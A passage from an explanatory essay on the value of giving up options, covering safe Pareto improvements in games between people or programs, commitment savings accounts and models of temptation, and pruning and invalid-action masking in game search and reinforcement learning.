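2. Players play games with the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if one becomes the other when we relabel the actions and, for each player, multiply all payoffs by a positive number and add a constant.

Under the first assumption, Ann and Bob play the original game as if mild weapons did not exist. Under the second, they make the same choices with mild weapons that they would have made with strong ones, and nobody has to predict what those choices are.

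The ban helps when both sides are optimistic. If Ann and Bob each expect to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5. No fixed outcome can give them both that much, because their payoffs in the two mutually armed corners never add up to more than 8. Both can still accept the ban. If Ann is right, she gets 5 as before, and if she is wrong, she does better than she would have without the ban.

### Representatives with new instructions

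The example requires mild weapons whose payoffs exactly match those of the strong ones, which is a demanding condition. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022), which introduced the idea, relaxes this condition by letting principals send representatives to play for them. The principals can change both the actions available to their representatives and the payoffs the representatives pursue.

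In one example, two countries want the same desert. Each can send its army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or hold back. As in the weapons game, going without an army is a dominated choice. If both send armies and demand the desert, they get −3 each. If both send only leaders and demand it, there is no war and they get 1 each. Banning armies would change the structure of the game. Demanding the desert would become safe, so both would do it, and a country that had expected to win outright and get 2 would get only 1.

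So the principals ban armies and also tell their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as a loss of 3, perhaps by paying them accordingly. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the original dispute and, by the second assumption, make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, two leaders now make incompatible demands instead, and each country gets 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer make each side's instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could secretly send its army.

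Occasionally one principal can make both sides better off by restricting only its own agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it, which harms both. The first robot's owner can rule out theft and adjust the robot's payoffs so that the rest of the game keeps its structure. The second robot then stops guarding, and both owners gain.

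### How hard such bans are to find

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, returned to plain bans, which leave everyone's payoffs unchanged. They proved that checking whether a proposed ban is a safe Pareto improvement is as hard as graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Researchers believe graph isomorphism lies between the easy problems and the NP-complete ones in difficulty. Checking a ban remains this hard even if only one player gives up a single action. Finding out whether any suitable ban exists is NP-complete, even if there are two players and only one gives up actions.

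These are worst cases, and the weapons game takes a minute to check by hand. A bigger obstacle is that few bans are suitable. If the payoff for both swerving with mild weapons were 4.1 instead of 4, the two corners would no longer match and the second assumption would not apply. One might still expect similar play, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Token games with payments

In a token game, each player writes down a token action, the players reveal them simultaneously, and a prior agreement determines what they actually do. Because the agreement can specify lotteries over real outcomes, the players can adjust the token game's payoffs until its structure matches the original game's. Finding a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is computationally easy.

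Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments between the players. Their example produces the mild-weapon payoffs without any mild weapons. It starts from ordinary chicken and gives Bob one more action, Concede, which yields 8 for Ann and 0 for him whatever she does. Swerving is always better for Bob, so he would never concede by default. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can share it:

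- If Ann's token is Dare and Bob's is Swerve, Bob concedes and Ann pays him 3, which gives 5 and 3.
- If the tokens are the other way round, Bob concedes and she pays him 5, which gives 3 and 5.
- If both tokens are Swerve, Bob concedes and she pays him 4, which gives 4 each.
- If both tokens are Dare, they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives −2 each on average.

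The last rule keeps the outcome of two Dare tokens bad enough to preserve the structure of the original game. The players could instead agree never to crash, but if two Dare tokens led to both swerving, writing Dare would carry no risk. Both would write it and get 3 each, and a player who would otherwise have won 5 would be worse off for signing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a way for players to sell the value that would otherwise be wasted. In chicken without Concede, every outcome except the crash totals 6, and payments alone cannot produce a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that if both tokens are Dare, they will swerve and pay 12 each to an outsider, which leaves them with −9 each, as a crash would. Before they play, they sell the right to that 24. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which both dare with probability 1/36, should pay up to 2/3 for it.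 Ann and Bob keep this money whatever happens. The buyer may lose the bet and must have no way of influencing the players.

To see how often such schemes are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 actions.

| What the players can commit to | A safe Pareto improvement exists | One exists that helps both |
|---|---|---|
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |
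| Token game without payments | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A single fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Payments help a great deal by the first measure and much less by the second. In 33% of all games, payments can help only one player and leave the other no better or worse off. The player who gains nothing has no reason to refuse the deal, but also no reason to put effort into it.

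Real disputes don't have independent random payoffs, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often each would work. A plain ban that matches outcomes one to one, as the weapons ban does, would do worse than any of these methods. With random payoffs, an exact match has probability zero unless repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves a single outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

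### Would the players play the new game the same way?

The guarantee depends on both assumptions. Suppose Ann and Bob would both have backed down with strong weapons, but feel bolder with mild ones and both dare. They get −2 each instead of 3, so the "safe" ban leaves each of them 5 worse off.

A good argument for the second assumption is that a player who maximises expected payoff and holds the same beliefs about the opponent in both games will choose the same action in both. But those beliefs may differ, because a border war and a contest with mild weapons may remind people of different precedents and lead them to expect different behaviour. The assumption seems safer for two copies of a program that are given only a table of payoffs than for two governments with a shared history.

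Someone who rejects the second assumption still needs another way to compare the games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) argues that predicting which equilibrium players will reach is an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem, but that assumptions about how two games relate are often plausible. The first assumption is more widely accepted, although many people cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

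### Who checks that they comply?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper focuses on promises that others can check by watching the game. If Ann promises not to use strong weapons and then uses them, everyone will know, and she can be punished by a court or lose her reputation. Checking a representative's instructions is harder, because someone has to find out what payoffs the representative is really pursuing.

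If cheating is detected only after the fact, the ban can punish it but not prevent it, so the size of the penalty matters. If Ann is sure that Bob will comply, she can gain at most 7 by cheating (10 instead of 3), and any fine above 7 deters her. If she suspects that Bob will arm strongly and then swerve, mild weapons give her −10 and strong ones 5, so only a fine above 15 makes mild weapons her best choice whatever he does. Mutual suspicion therefore roughly doubles the fine needed, and someone must still be able to collect it from a country that has just won. Deng and Conitzer's models assume that each side sees exactly what the other has given up and that nobody can re-arm. They left cases where these assumptions fail to future work.

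### Does the prospect of a deal change what comes before it?

A safe Pareto improvement is safe relative to a given original game, but expecting one may change which game people enter. Suppose Ann can leave the disputed land alone, which gives her 3 and Bob 5, or start a dispute, in which case they will play the mixed equilibrium. With strong weapons, the dispute is worth 2.67 to each of them, so she stays away. If she expects a ban on those weapons, the dispute is worth 3.83 to each, so she starts it. Bob gains from the ban once the dispute has begun, but he gets 3.83 instead of the 5 he would have had if nobody had thought a ban possible.

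The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats this as an open problem in its research agenda. It compares the worry to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two conditions that a wary counterpart might impose. The first is that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if the counterpart had refused the deal. The second, stricter condition is that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known *in advance* that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not the counterpart accepts the deal, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. The group has not settled which condition is needed.

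In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) asked whether players would agree to such deals if they feared losing bargaining power. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A renegotiating program first works out what the two default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both players' programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. If a player is certain that the other side won't punish willingness to renegotiate, they will find some program of this kind at least as good as one that refuses to renegotiate.

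The players might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original quarrel. This happened in about 8% of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games with payments. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that, under similar assumptions, players are always willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In chicken, that means 1 each instead of −9. But if a clash is no worse for Ann than backing down, Bob will want some assurance that she has not made tougher demands as a result.

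### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), AI agents discover joint commitments by trial and error. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward, but takes into account how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit.

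In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned independently ended up defecting. Agents that could make binding agreements learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, which cut their combined losses from 4 to 2. They still defected whenever there was no agreement. They also learned to reject proposals in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected, so an agent that always defected could not exploit them.

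In another game, no single-step agreement helped both agents, because one could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common pool or free-ride on the others, one version of the training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. With this version, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

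Zhu and colleagues built enforcement into the environment, so no agent could break a commitment once everyone had made it. The prisoner's dilemma and the common pool also have an obvious deal. The researchers did not report results for Chicken, where each side wants a different deal.

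## Locked savings accounts and the theory of temptation

The drivers and rival countries in the last two sections gave up options in order to change what someone else would do. People also give up options to control their own later behavior. A parent who expects to spend the money for school fees before they are due may want a bank that refuses to return it until then.

### The SEED account

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested such an account with a small rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and, a month later, offered the account, called SEED, to a random 710 of them. Clients who opened one chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. The bank made exceptions only for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, and it required documents. SEED paid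 the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) signed up, although by the monotonicity argument nobody should have wanted the account.

After 12 months, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the group that received the offer, including clients who turned it down, than in a control group. That difference was about 81% of the average client's starting balance. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that the money came from clients' other accounts at the same bank, but they couldn't rule out that it came from savings kept elsewhere.

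The offer came with a home visit from a marketer who talked about saving and helped the client set a goal. The visit alone might have encouraged saving, so a third group got the same visit without the offer. Average savings grew more in the SEED group than in this one, but the difference could have been due to chance. The difference is clearer in the share of people who raised their savings by more than a fifth, which a few large savers can't distort. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher among people offered SEED than in the visit-only group. So the lock probably helped, but the 81% figure may include an effect of the visit, since it compares people who got both the visit and the offer with people who got neither.

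The benefits were also uneven. Half of the SEED accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who picked a target amount reached it within the year. Clients who already used their ordinary accounts regularly did not save more because of SEED.

To find out who wanted the lock, the researchers had asked everyone in the survey whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 26% chose the earlier money in the first question but were willing to wait in the second. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account. For men, the difference was 4.6 points and could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women, who usually manage the household's money in the Philippines, may be more aware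 of the problem and more motivated to solve it.

### Present bias

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) examines whether someone who has made the best possible plan will stick to it when free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as expected. It concludes that they generally won't. They will do so only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same whether they are planning in 1956 or in 1957.

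Later economists described a common departure from this, called present bias, with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. Suppose Dan's $\beta$ is 0.6 and he does not discount in any other way. To him, 300 pesos in a month are worth $0.6 \times 300 = 180$, so he takes 200 today. When both payments are six months or more away, he multiplies both by 0.6 and compares 120 with 180, so he plans to wait for the 300. But when the 200 comes due, it is immediate and he takes it.

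Strotz described two things people can do if they see this coming. They can commit themselves, either by making the later choice impossible or by arranging a penalty for it. Or they can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one they will actually follow. A SEED account with a fixed date is a commitment that makes the later choice impossible, because Dan cannot withdraw the money until that date.

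In this theory, an option harms Dan only if he is going to take it, so locking up his savings doesn't help him if he would leave the money alone anyway.

### Temptations that people resist

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed a theory in which an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. They considered someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime, as in Kreps's theory of menus. Kreps assumed that adding dishes never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replaced this with an assumption called set betweenness. If menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, then the menu that combines them lies between the two:

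$$A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Adding the dishes in $B$ to $A$ can therefore make $A$ worse, but not worse than $B$ alone.

They proved that a person's ranking of menus satisfies set betweenness and three more standard assumptions exactly when some formula of this kind represents it:

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

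Here $u(x)$ is how good dish $x$ is for someone when it is the only dish on the menu, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime, the person picks the dish with the highest $u(x) + v(x)$. The last term is the value of $v$ for the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not they eat it. If they choose $x$, self-control makes them worse off by that value minus $v(x)$.

Suppose a salad has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, and a cake has $u = 1$ and $v = 3$.

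| Menu | Choice | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | (5 + 0) − 3 = 2 |
| Cake only | Cake | (1 + 3) − 3 = 1 |

With both on the menu, the person orders the salad, because its total of 5 is higher than the cake's 4. But having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value by 3, so they would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve it. If the cake's temptation rises to 5, its total becomes 6 and the person orders it instead. The menu with both is then worth $6 - 5 = 1$, the same as a menu with only cake.

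Both theories can explain a person who gives in to temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, note that in finite settings their approach can reproduce all the behaviour that present-bias models produce. Their approach can also explain why someone who orders the salad every time would still pay to avoid the restaurant with cake. Present bias cannot explain this, since the cake never changes what they eat.

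The SEED results do not settle which theory is right. Ashraf and colleagues say the results support either or both. Better evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Toussaert (2018), in which people doing a tedious task could block their own access to a tempting story. John (2018) reports in *When Commitment Fails* that between 23% and 36% of Toussaert's participants were people who resist temptation but find it hard to do so.

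The theories also differ on who gains from a removal. Under present bias, Dan's earlier self gets what he planned and his later self loses what he wants at the time. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing an option can therefore never be a clear improvement in Strotz's model. In their own model, the person's preferences never change, so removing the cake clearly makes the person better off. But this follows from how they set up the model, so it doesn't refute the view that the person craving cake at lunchtime should also have a say.

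### Savers who chose too weak a penalty

Both theories so far assume that people know how they will behave. John tested what happens when they have to design their own commitment. She recruited 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines who were expecting a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. A marketer helped them draw up a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. A random half were also offered an account that made the plan binding. Clients who accepted had to pay in a fixed instalment every week or two, and if they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave a penalty to charity. They chose the penalty themselves, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. Another quarter of the sample were offered an account with the same withdrawal lock as SEED, and the remaining quarter were offered only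 the ordinary account.

By the goal date each person had set, the offer of the instalment account had raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, compared with 148 for the withdrawal lock. The lock raised savings per month by almost exactly as much as SEED had, which makes the original result more credible.

But 63 of the 114 people who took the instalment account (55%) defaulted, and 31 of them lost everything they had put in. Emergencies do not appear to have been the main cause, because 35 people stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas emergencies should have spread defaults over the whole savings period. People also reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week.

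John's explanation is that many savers had only partial self-knowledge. They knew that they were present-biased but underestimated how strongly. Suppose Dan must put aside 120 pesos now for something that will be worth 150 later. With $\beta = 0.6$, the later benefit is worth 90 to him when the time comes to pay, which is 30 too little. He will therefore save only if the penalty for not saving is at least 30. What he does depends on what he believes about himself:

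- If he knows that his $\beta$ is 0.6, he chooses a penalty of 30 and saves.
- If he thinks it is 0.7, he expects to value the benefit at 105 and chooses a penalty of 15. When the time comes, paying 15 is better than saving at a loss of 30, so he defaults.
- If he thinks it is 0.9, he expects to value the benefit at 135 and to save without any penalty, so he doesn't sign up. He saves nothing, but he also pays nothing.

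So a little self-knowledge can be worse than none. Even full self-knowledge does not always lead people to sign up. An emergency could leave Dan unable to save and still owing the penalty, so someone who knows they need a large penalty may sensibly decline to sign up.

The offer of a commitment is itself an extra option, and in the second case it harms Dan because he misjudges its value. His mistake violates the monotonicity argument's assumption that the chooser evaluates options accurately.

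The data fit this account fairly well. Eighty percent of clients chose the smallest penalty allowed. People who gave present-biased answers about money but reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Yet only 22% of the defaulters, about 14 people, were present-biased by the survey's measure, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Clients with little say over their household's budget also defaulted more often, so family arguments about the weekly payment probably played a part. John presents weak penalties only as a possible explanation.

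It is also hard to say whether the offer did more good than harm. Two thirds of the successful savers asked for a second round, compared with 29% of the defaulters. John calculates that the 51 successful savers could have repaid all the defaulters' penalties by paying 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average savings goal, though they were not required to.

Removing an option outright avoids the risk of setting too small a penalty, but it helps only if it removes the right option. The withdrawal lock stopped people from taking money out but didn't require them to put more in, and 79% of the clients who chose it made no deposit after the first. Clients who had locked their money until a set date at least got it back, but those who had chosen a target amount could not recover their opening deposit unless they kept saving. After two years, the bank would start deducting fees from that deposit.

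John also compared her results with other commitment experiments. Smokers in the Philippines could put money in an account and lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Of those who signed up, 66% failed, although the offer increased the share of people who quit by 3 percentage points. By contrast, data-entry workers who agreed to lose half their day's pay if they missed a target met it 97.4% of the time. Their stakes were large and they had set cautious targets.

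### Does wanting a shorter menu reveal temptation?

If people choose commitments mainly to control themselves, those most aware of their self-control problems should want them most. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each could choose between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym a minimum number of times in the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem has no reason to add the condition. But 64% added it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

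The researchers then offered the reverse contract, which paid the 80 dollars only if the member went to the gym *fewer* times than the threshold. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold, even though few people need help going to the gym less. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, which suggests that many of them misjudged what they were signing.

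Carrera and colleagues also measured separately how much people wanted to change their own behaviour. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about 8 dollars. If they would pay more than that, they presumably want the incentive because it will get them to the gym more often. By this measure, people on average wanted to exercise more than they expected to, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to take the contracts. Members who were told that people at their gym tend to overestimate how often they will go became more aware of the problem but less likely to take a contract. That fits John's argument that people who know themselves well may avoid commitments.

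Members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition made 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. But people who chose the contracts lost an estimated average of 8 to 19 dollars, depending on the threshold, even after counting the health benefits. Many missed their target and lost the 80 dollars. Their average $\beta$ was 0.55, but they believed it was 0.84. Paying members for each visit could have increased exercise by the same amount at a lower cost to society.

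These results mean that the number of people who sign up for a commitment is poor evidence of how many need one. They don't overturn the SEED finding that present-biased answers predicted demand among women, because SEED was a different product offered to a different population.

People can also want a lock for reasons other than their own temptation. A saver may want to tell relatives truthfully that the money is out of reach. In John's experiment, people who faced strong financial claims from others were more likely to take the withdrawal lock. They were not more likely to take the instalment account, which let them withdraw money at any time by defaulting. Ashraf and colleagues considered whether women were hiding money from their husbands, but married women were no more likely than single women to open a SEED account. That comparison doesn't rule out hiding money from other relatives,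 since single women may have been hiding it from their parents.

Someone might prefer the salad-only restaurant because they dislike reading long menus, so the preference does not prove that cake tempts them. Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem shows only that a person who ranks menus in a certain way chooses *as if* tempted, just as Kreps's theorem shows that a person whose rankings meet its conditions chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes.

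Real temptation may also violate set betweenness. Suppose the restaurant adds an ice cream exactly as good and as tempting as the cake. Salad with cake and salad with ice cream are each worth 2, so set betweenness requires a menu with all three to be worth 2 as well. But someone who can cope with one dessert and finds two exhausting would value that menu at less than 2. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could accumulate like this, or vary at random, and say they excluded such cases to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness is too restrictive for this reason among others.

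*Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) keeps set betweenness but changes how the difficulty of resisting grows with temptation. In the original formula, each extra unit of temptation adds the same amount of difficulty. The new formula lets each unit add more than the last, so a very tempting cake can be disproportionately hard to turn down. None of these objections shows that extra options are harmless. They concern how much harm an untaken option does, and whether one can infer that harm from a person's choice of menu.

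### How much choice to keep

If Dan knew what he would need each month, the best commitment would fix his spending in advance. But he might fall ill or have to repair his roof, and then he would want some freedom to spend more. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which options a person should remove if they expect both temptation and new information that nobody else can verify.

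Suppose Dan has 100 pesos to divide between spending $c$ now and savings $k$ for later. His need for money now, $\theta$, is equally likely to be low (0.8) or high (1.2). In advance, he wants to maximise the first expression below, but when the time comes he will maximise the second:

$$\theta \ln c + \ln k \qquad\qquad \theta \ln c + \beta \ln k$$

Under the first, he would spend 44 pesos when his need is low and 55 when it is high. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and he is free to choose, he will spend 47 or 57 instead. He can fix this completely by removing every option except 44 and 55. When his need is low, he picks 44 because 55 is too far above the 47 he wants. When it is high, he picks 55. He still adjusts his spending to his need, but no longer overspends.

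If $\beta$ is 0.5, Dan wants to spend 62 pesos even when his need is low, which is more than he planned to spend when it was high. Offered a choice of 44 or 55, he would always take 55. Any menu that got him to spend less when his need is low would now serve him worse than a fixed amount, so the best he can do is commit to spending 50 whatever happens. With two levels of need, Amador and colleagues find that removing all choice is best whenever $\beta$ is no greater than the low need divided by the high one, which here is 2/3. Dan should keep less choice when temptation is stronger relative to the variation in need.

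When needs can take many values, the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, this is the only restriction required, and people can save as much more as they like. A minimum helps because people with the greatest needs would, if left free, spend more than their earlier selves would have wanted for *any* level of need, so allowing that extra spending has no benefit. Amador and colleagues obtained similar results whether they modelled temptation as present bias or as Gul and Pesendorfer do.

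Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that the best arrangement sometimes lets a person spend more but destroys some of their money if they do, so that only those who really need to spend will accept the loss. A penalty can therefore be useful even when the option to spend more could be removed entirely. This corrected the conclusion in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* that, with two levels of need, the best restriction never has to destroy money.

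Another solution is to check whether the need is real. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared studied a decision-maker who can either choose freely up to a limit or ask for an audit. If the limit is tight enough, the audited decision-maker can take whatever action the facts justify. They found that this arrangement is best when audits are cheap enough. SEED's emergency rule worked in much the same way. A client who brought in a hospital bill could withdraw early, while everyone else's savings stayed locked. Nobody used the rule in the first six months.

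## Search and learning with fewer moves to consider

Savers lock up money because they expect their preferences to change. A chess program has the same goal throughout a game, but evaluating moves takes time and its evaluations can be wrong. Programmers therefore use pruning, which means dropping moves before fully evaluating them. Some pruning methods provably leave the program's choice unchanged and only save time, while others can discard the best move.

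### Pruning that cannot change the answer

Suppose Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game. Ann picks one of three moves, Bob picks one of three replies, and the game ends. The table gives Ann's payoffs, which Bob wants to keep low.

| Ann's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| **B** | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| **C** | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Bob will always pick the lowest number in the row, so A is worth 5 to Ann, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. A program that checks everything looks at nine final positions. Alpha-beta search finds the same move with less work:

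1. It looks at all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 5.
2. It looks at the first reply to B, which gives Ann 3. B is therefore worth at most 3, and Ann will prefer A whatever the other two replies lead to. The program skips them.
3. It looks at the first reply to C, which gives Ann 2, and skips the other two for the same reason.

That makes five positions instead of nine. In a longer game, the program tracks two numbers, the payoff Ann can already secure (alpha) and the payoff Bob can already hold her to (beta). It abandons a line of play once its payoff cannot fall between the two.

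The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program had considered C first, then B, then A, and had looked at Bob's best reply last each time, it would still have chosen A, but only after checking all nine positions.

Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the best case, in which the program always looks at the best move first. If every position has $W$ moves and the program looks $D$ moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, it examines

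$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

final positions, where the brackets round $D/2$ up and down. For Ann's game, this gives $3 + 3 - 1 = 5$. Chess has about 35 moves per position, according to Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking $35^4 = 1{,}500{,}625$ final positions without pruning, but only $35^2 + 35^2 - 1 = 2{,}449$ in the best case with it.

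A program with a fixed amount of time can use this saving to look further ahead. In the best case, alpha-beta search needs 1,543,499 final positions to look seven moves ahead, about 3% more than a full search needs to look four moves ahead. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) note in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* that deeper search generally goes with stronger play.

No program can be sure of trying the best move first, since finding that move is the purpose of the search. But programs can guess well, for example by starting with captures or with the move that looked best in a shallower search. Plaat and colleagues measured this in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where a move allowed the program to skip the rest, the first move tried did so over 90% of the time when the program had searched the position deeply, and about 75% of the time near the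 bottom of the tree in the worst case, Othello.

### Pruning that can discard the best move

A program can save even more by dropping moves that merely look bad. If it keeps only the six most promising moves in each position, it examines $6^4 = 1{,}296$ final positions when looking four moves ahead, about half of alpha-beta's best case. Marsland called this pruning "error prone and dangerous". Suppose sacrificing a queen forces checkmate three moves later. A program that drops the sacrifice because it loses a queen will never find that checkmate, however deeply it searches the other moves.

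Small error rates also compound along a line of play. If a filter keeps the best move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 19% chance of discarding the best move at least once in four moves.

For decades, most programmers insisted on trying every move. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls the shock in 2006 when Monte Carlo tree search, which samples moves and deliberately skips some, played Go much better than the older method. AlphaGo, which combined this search with neural networks, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

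In programs of this kind, a learned policy first gives each move a probability, based on experience of other games. The search then simulates many continuations. As *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes, each simulation follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. A common form of the sum is

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of simulations from this position, and $c$ is a constant. The policy's opinion matters most at the start, and the measured results matter more as they accumulate.

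Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has tried only one move, which has a policy probability of 40% and an average result of 0.1. Another move wins the game, but the search provisionally scores it as 0 because it is untried. If the policy gives the winning move a probability of 10%, the search tries it after six simulations. If the policy gives it 0.1%, the search needs more than 10,000, so a program with time for only 800 will never try the move, even though it is legal.

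*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that the provisional score a program assigns to untried moves can also affect its play, even after a very long search, because many moves deep in the tree always remain untried.

A longer search can correct a move's low probability, but it can't recover a move that has been permanently cut. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a program for a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. The program dropped a move for the rest of the search if the policy gave it a probability below 0.1% and its predicted value was no better than that of the position before it. This was most harmful when the program had plenty of time and so had the least need to save it. In one slow game, the program dropped a move that would have stopped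 a checkmate threat.

Researchers now use similar methods to help language models reason. *DynaAct* (2025) selects a small set of candidate reasoning steps from a much larger one. Its scoring function scores a candidate lower when the set is already large, which can favour a varied set over several versions of the same idea.

### Masking impossible actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Most of what it could try may be impossible at any given moment. The video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions in one common setup, including buying items that the player cannot yet afford. Invalid-action masking removes the impossible ones as follows:

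1. A neural network gives every action a score.
2. The mask replaces the score of each impossible action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000.
3. The program turns the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax formula, $e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Impossible actions now have a probability of practically zero.
4. The program picks an action at random according to these probabilities, observes the reward, and adjusts the network.

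*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a score of 1, and so a 25% probability. If the third is impossible, masking gives the other three 33% each. If the program then picks the first action and gets a reward of 1, learning without the mask changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the third action's score stays the same. This matters because that action may be possible, and useful, in another situation.

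Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game where workers gather resources. They masked only the choices of which unit to command and which to attack, so agents could still take other invalid actions. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, over four runs. The penalty column gives the best of four settings, from 0 to −1 per invalid action.

| Map size | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
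|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The agent usually had two units it could command, so a square picked at random held one of them 1 time in 8 on the smallest map, but 1 time in 288 on the largest. Agents without a mask therefore rarely did anything that earned a reward. Harsh penalties for invalid actions made this worse by discouraging exploration. With a penalty of −1 per invalid action, agents earned nothing even on the smallest map.

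*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why training without a mask goes badly. In the game Craftax, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Everywhere else, descending is useless, so the agent learns to avoid it. Because the same network handles all situations, the agent also becomes less likely to descend on staircases it has not reached yet. The probability of descending on a staircase started at 1 in 43 and fell below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

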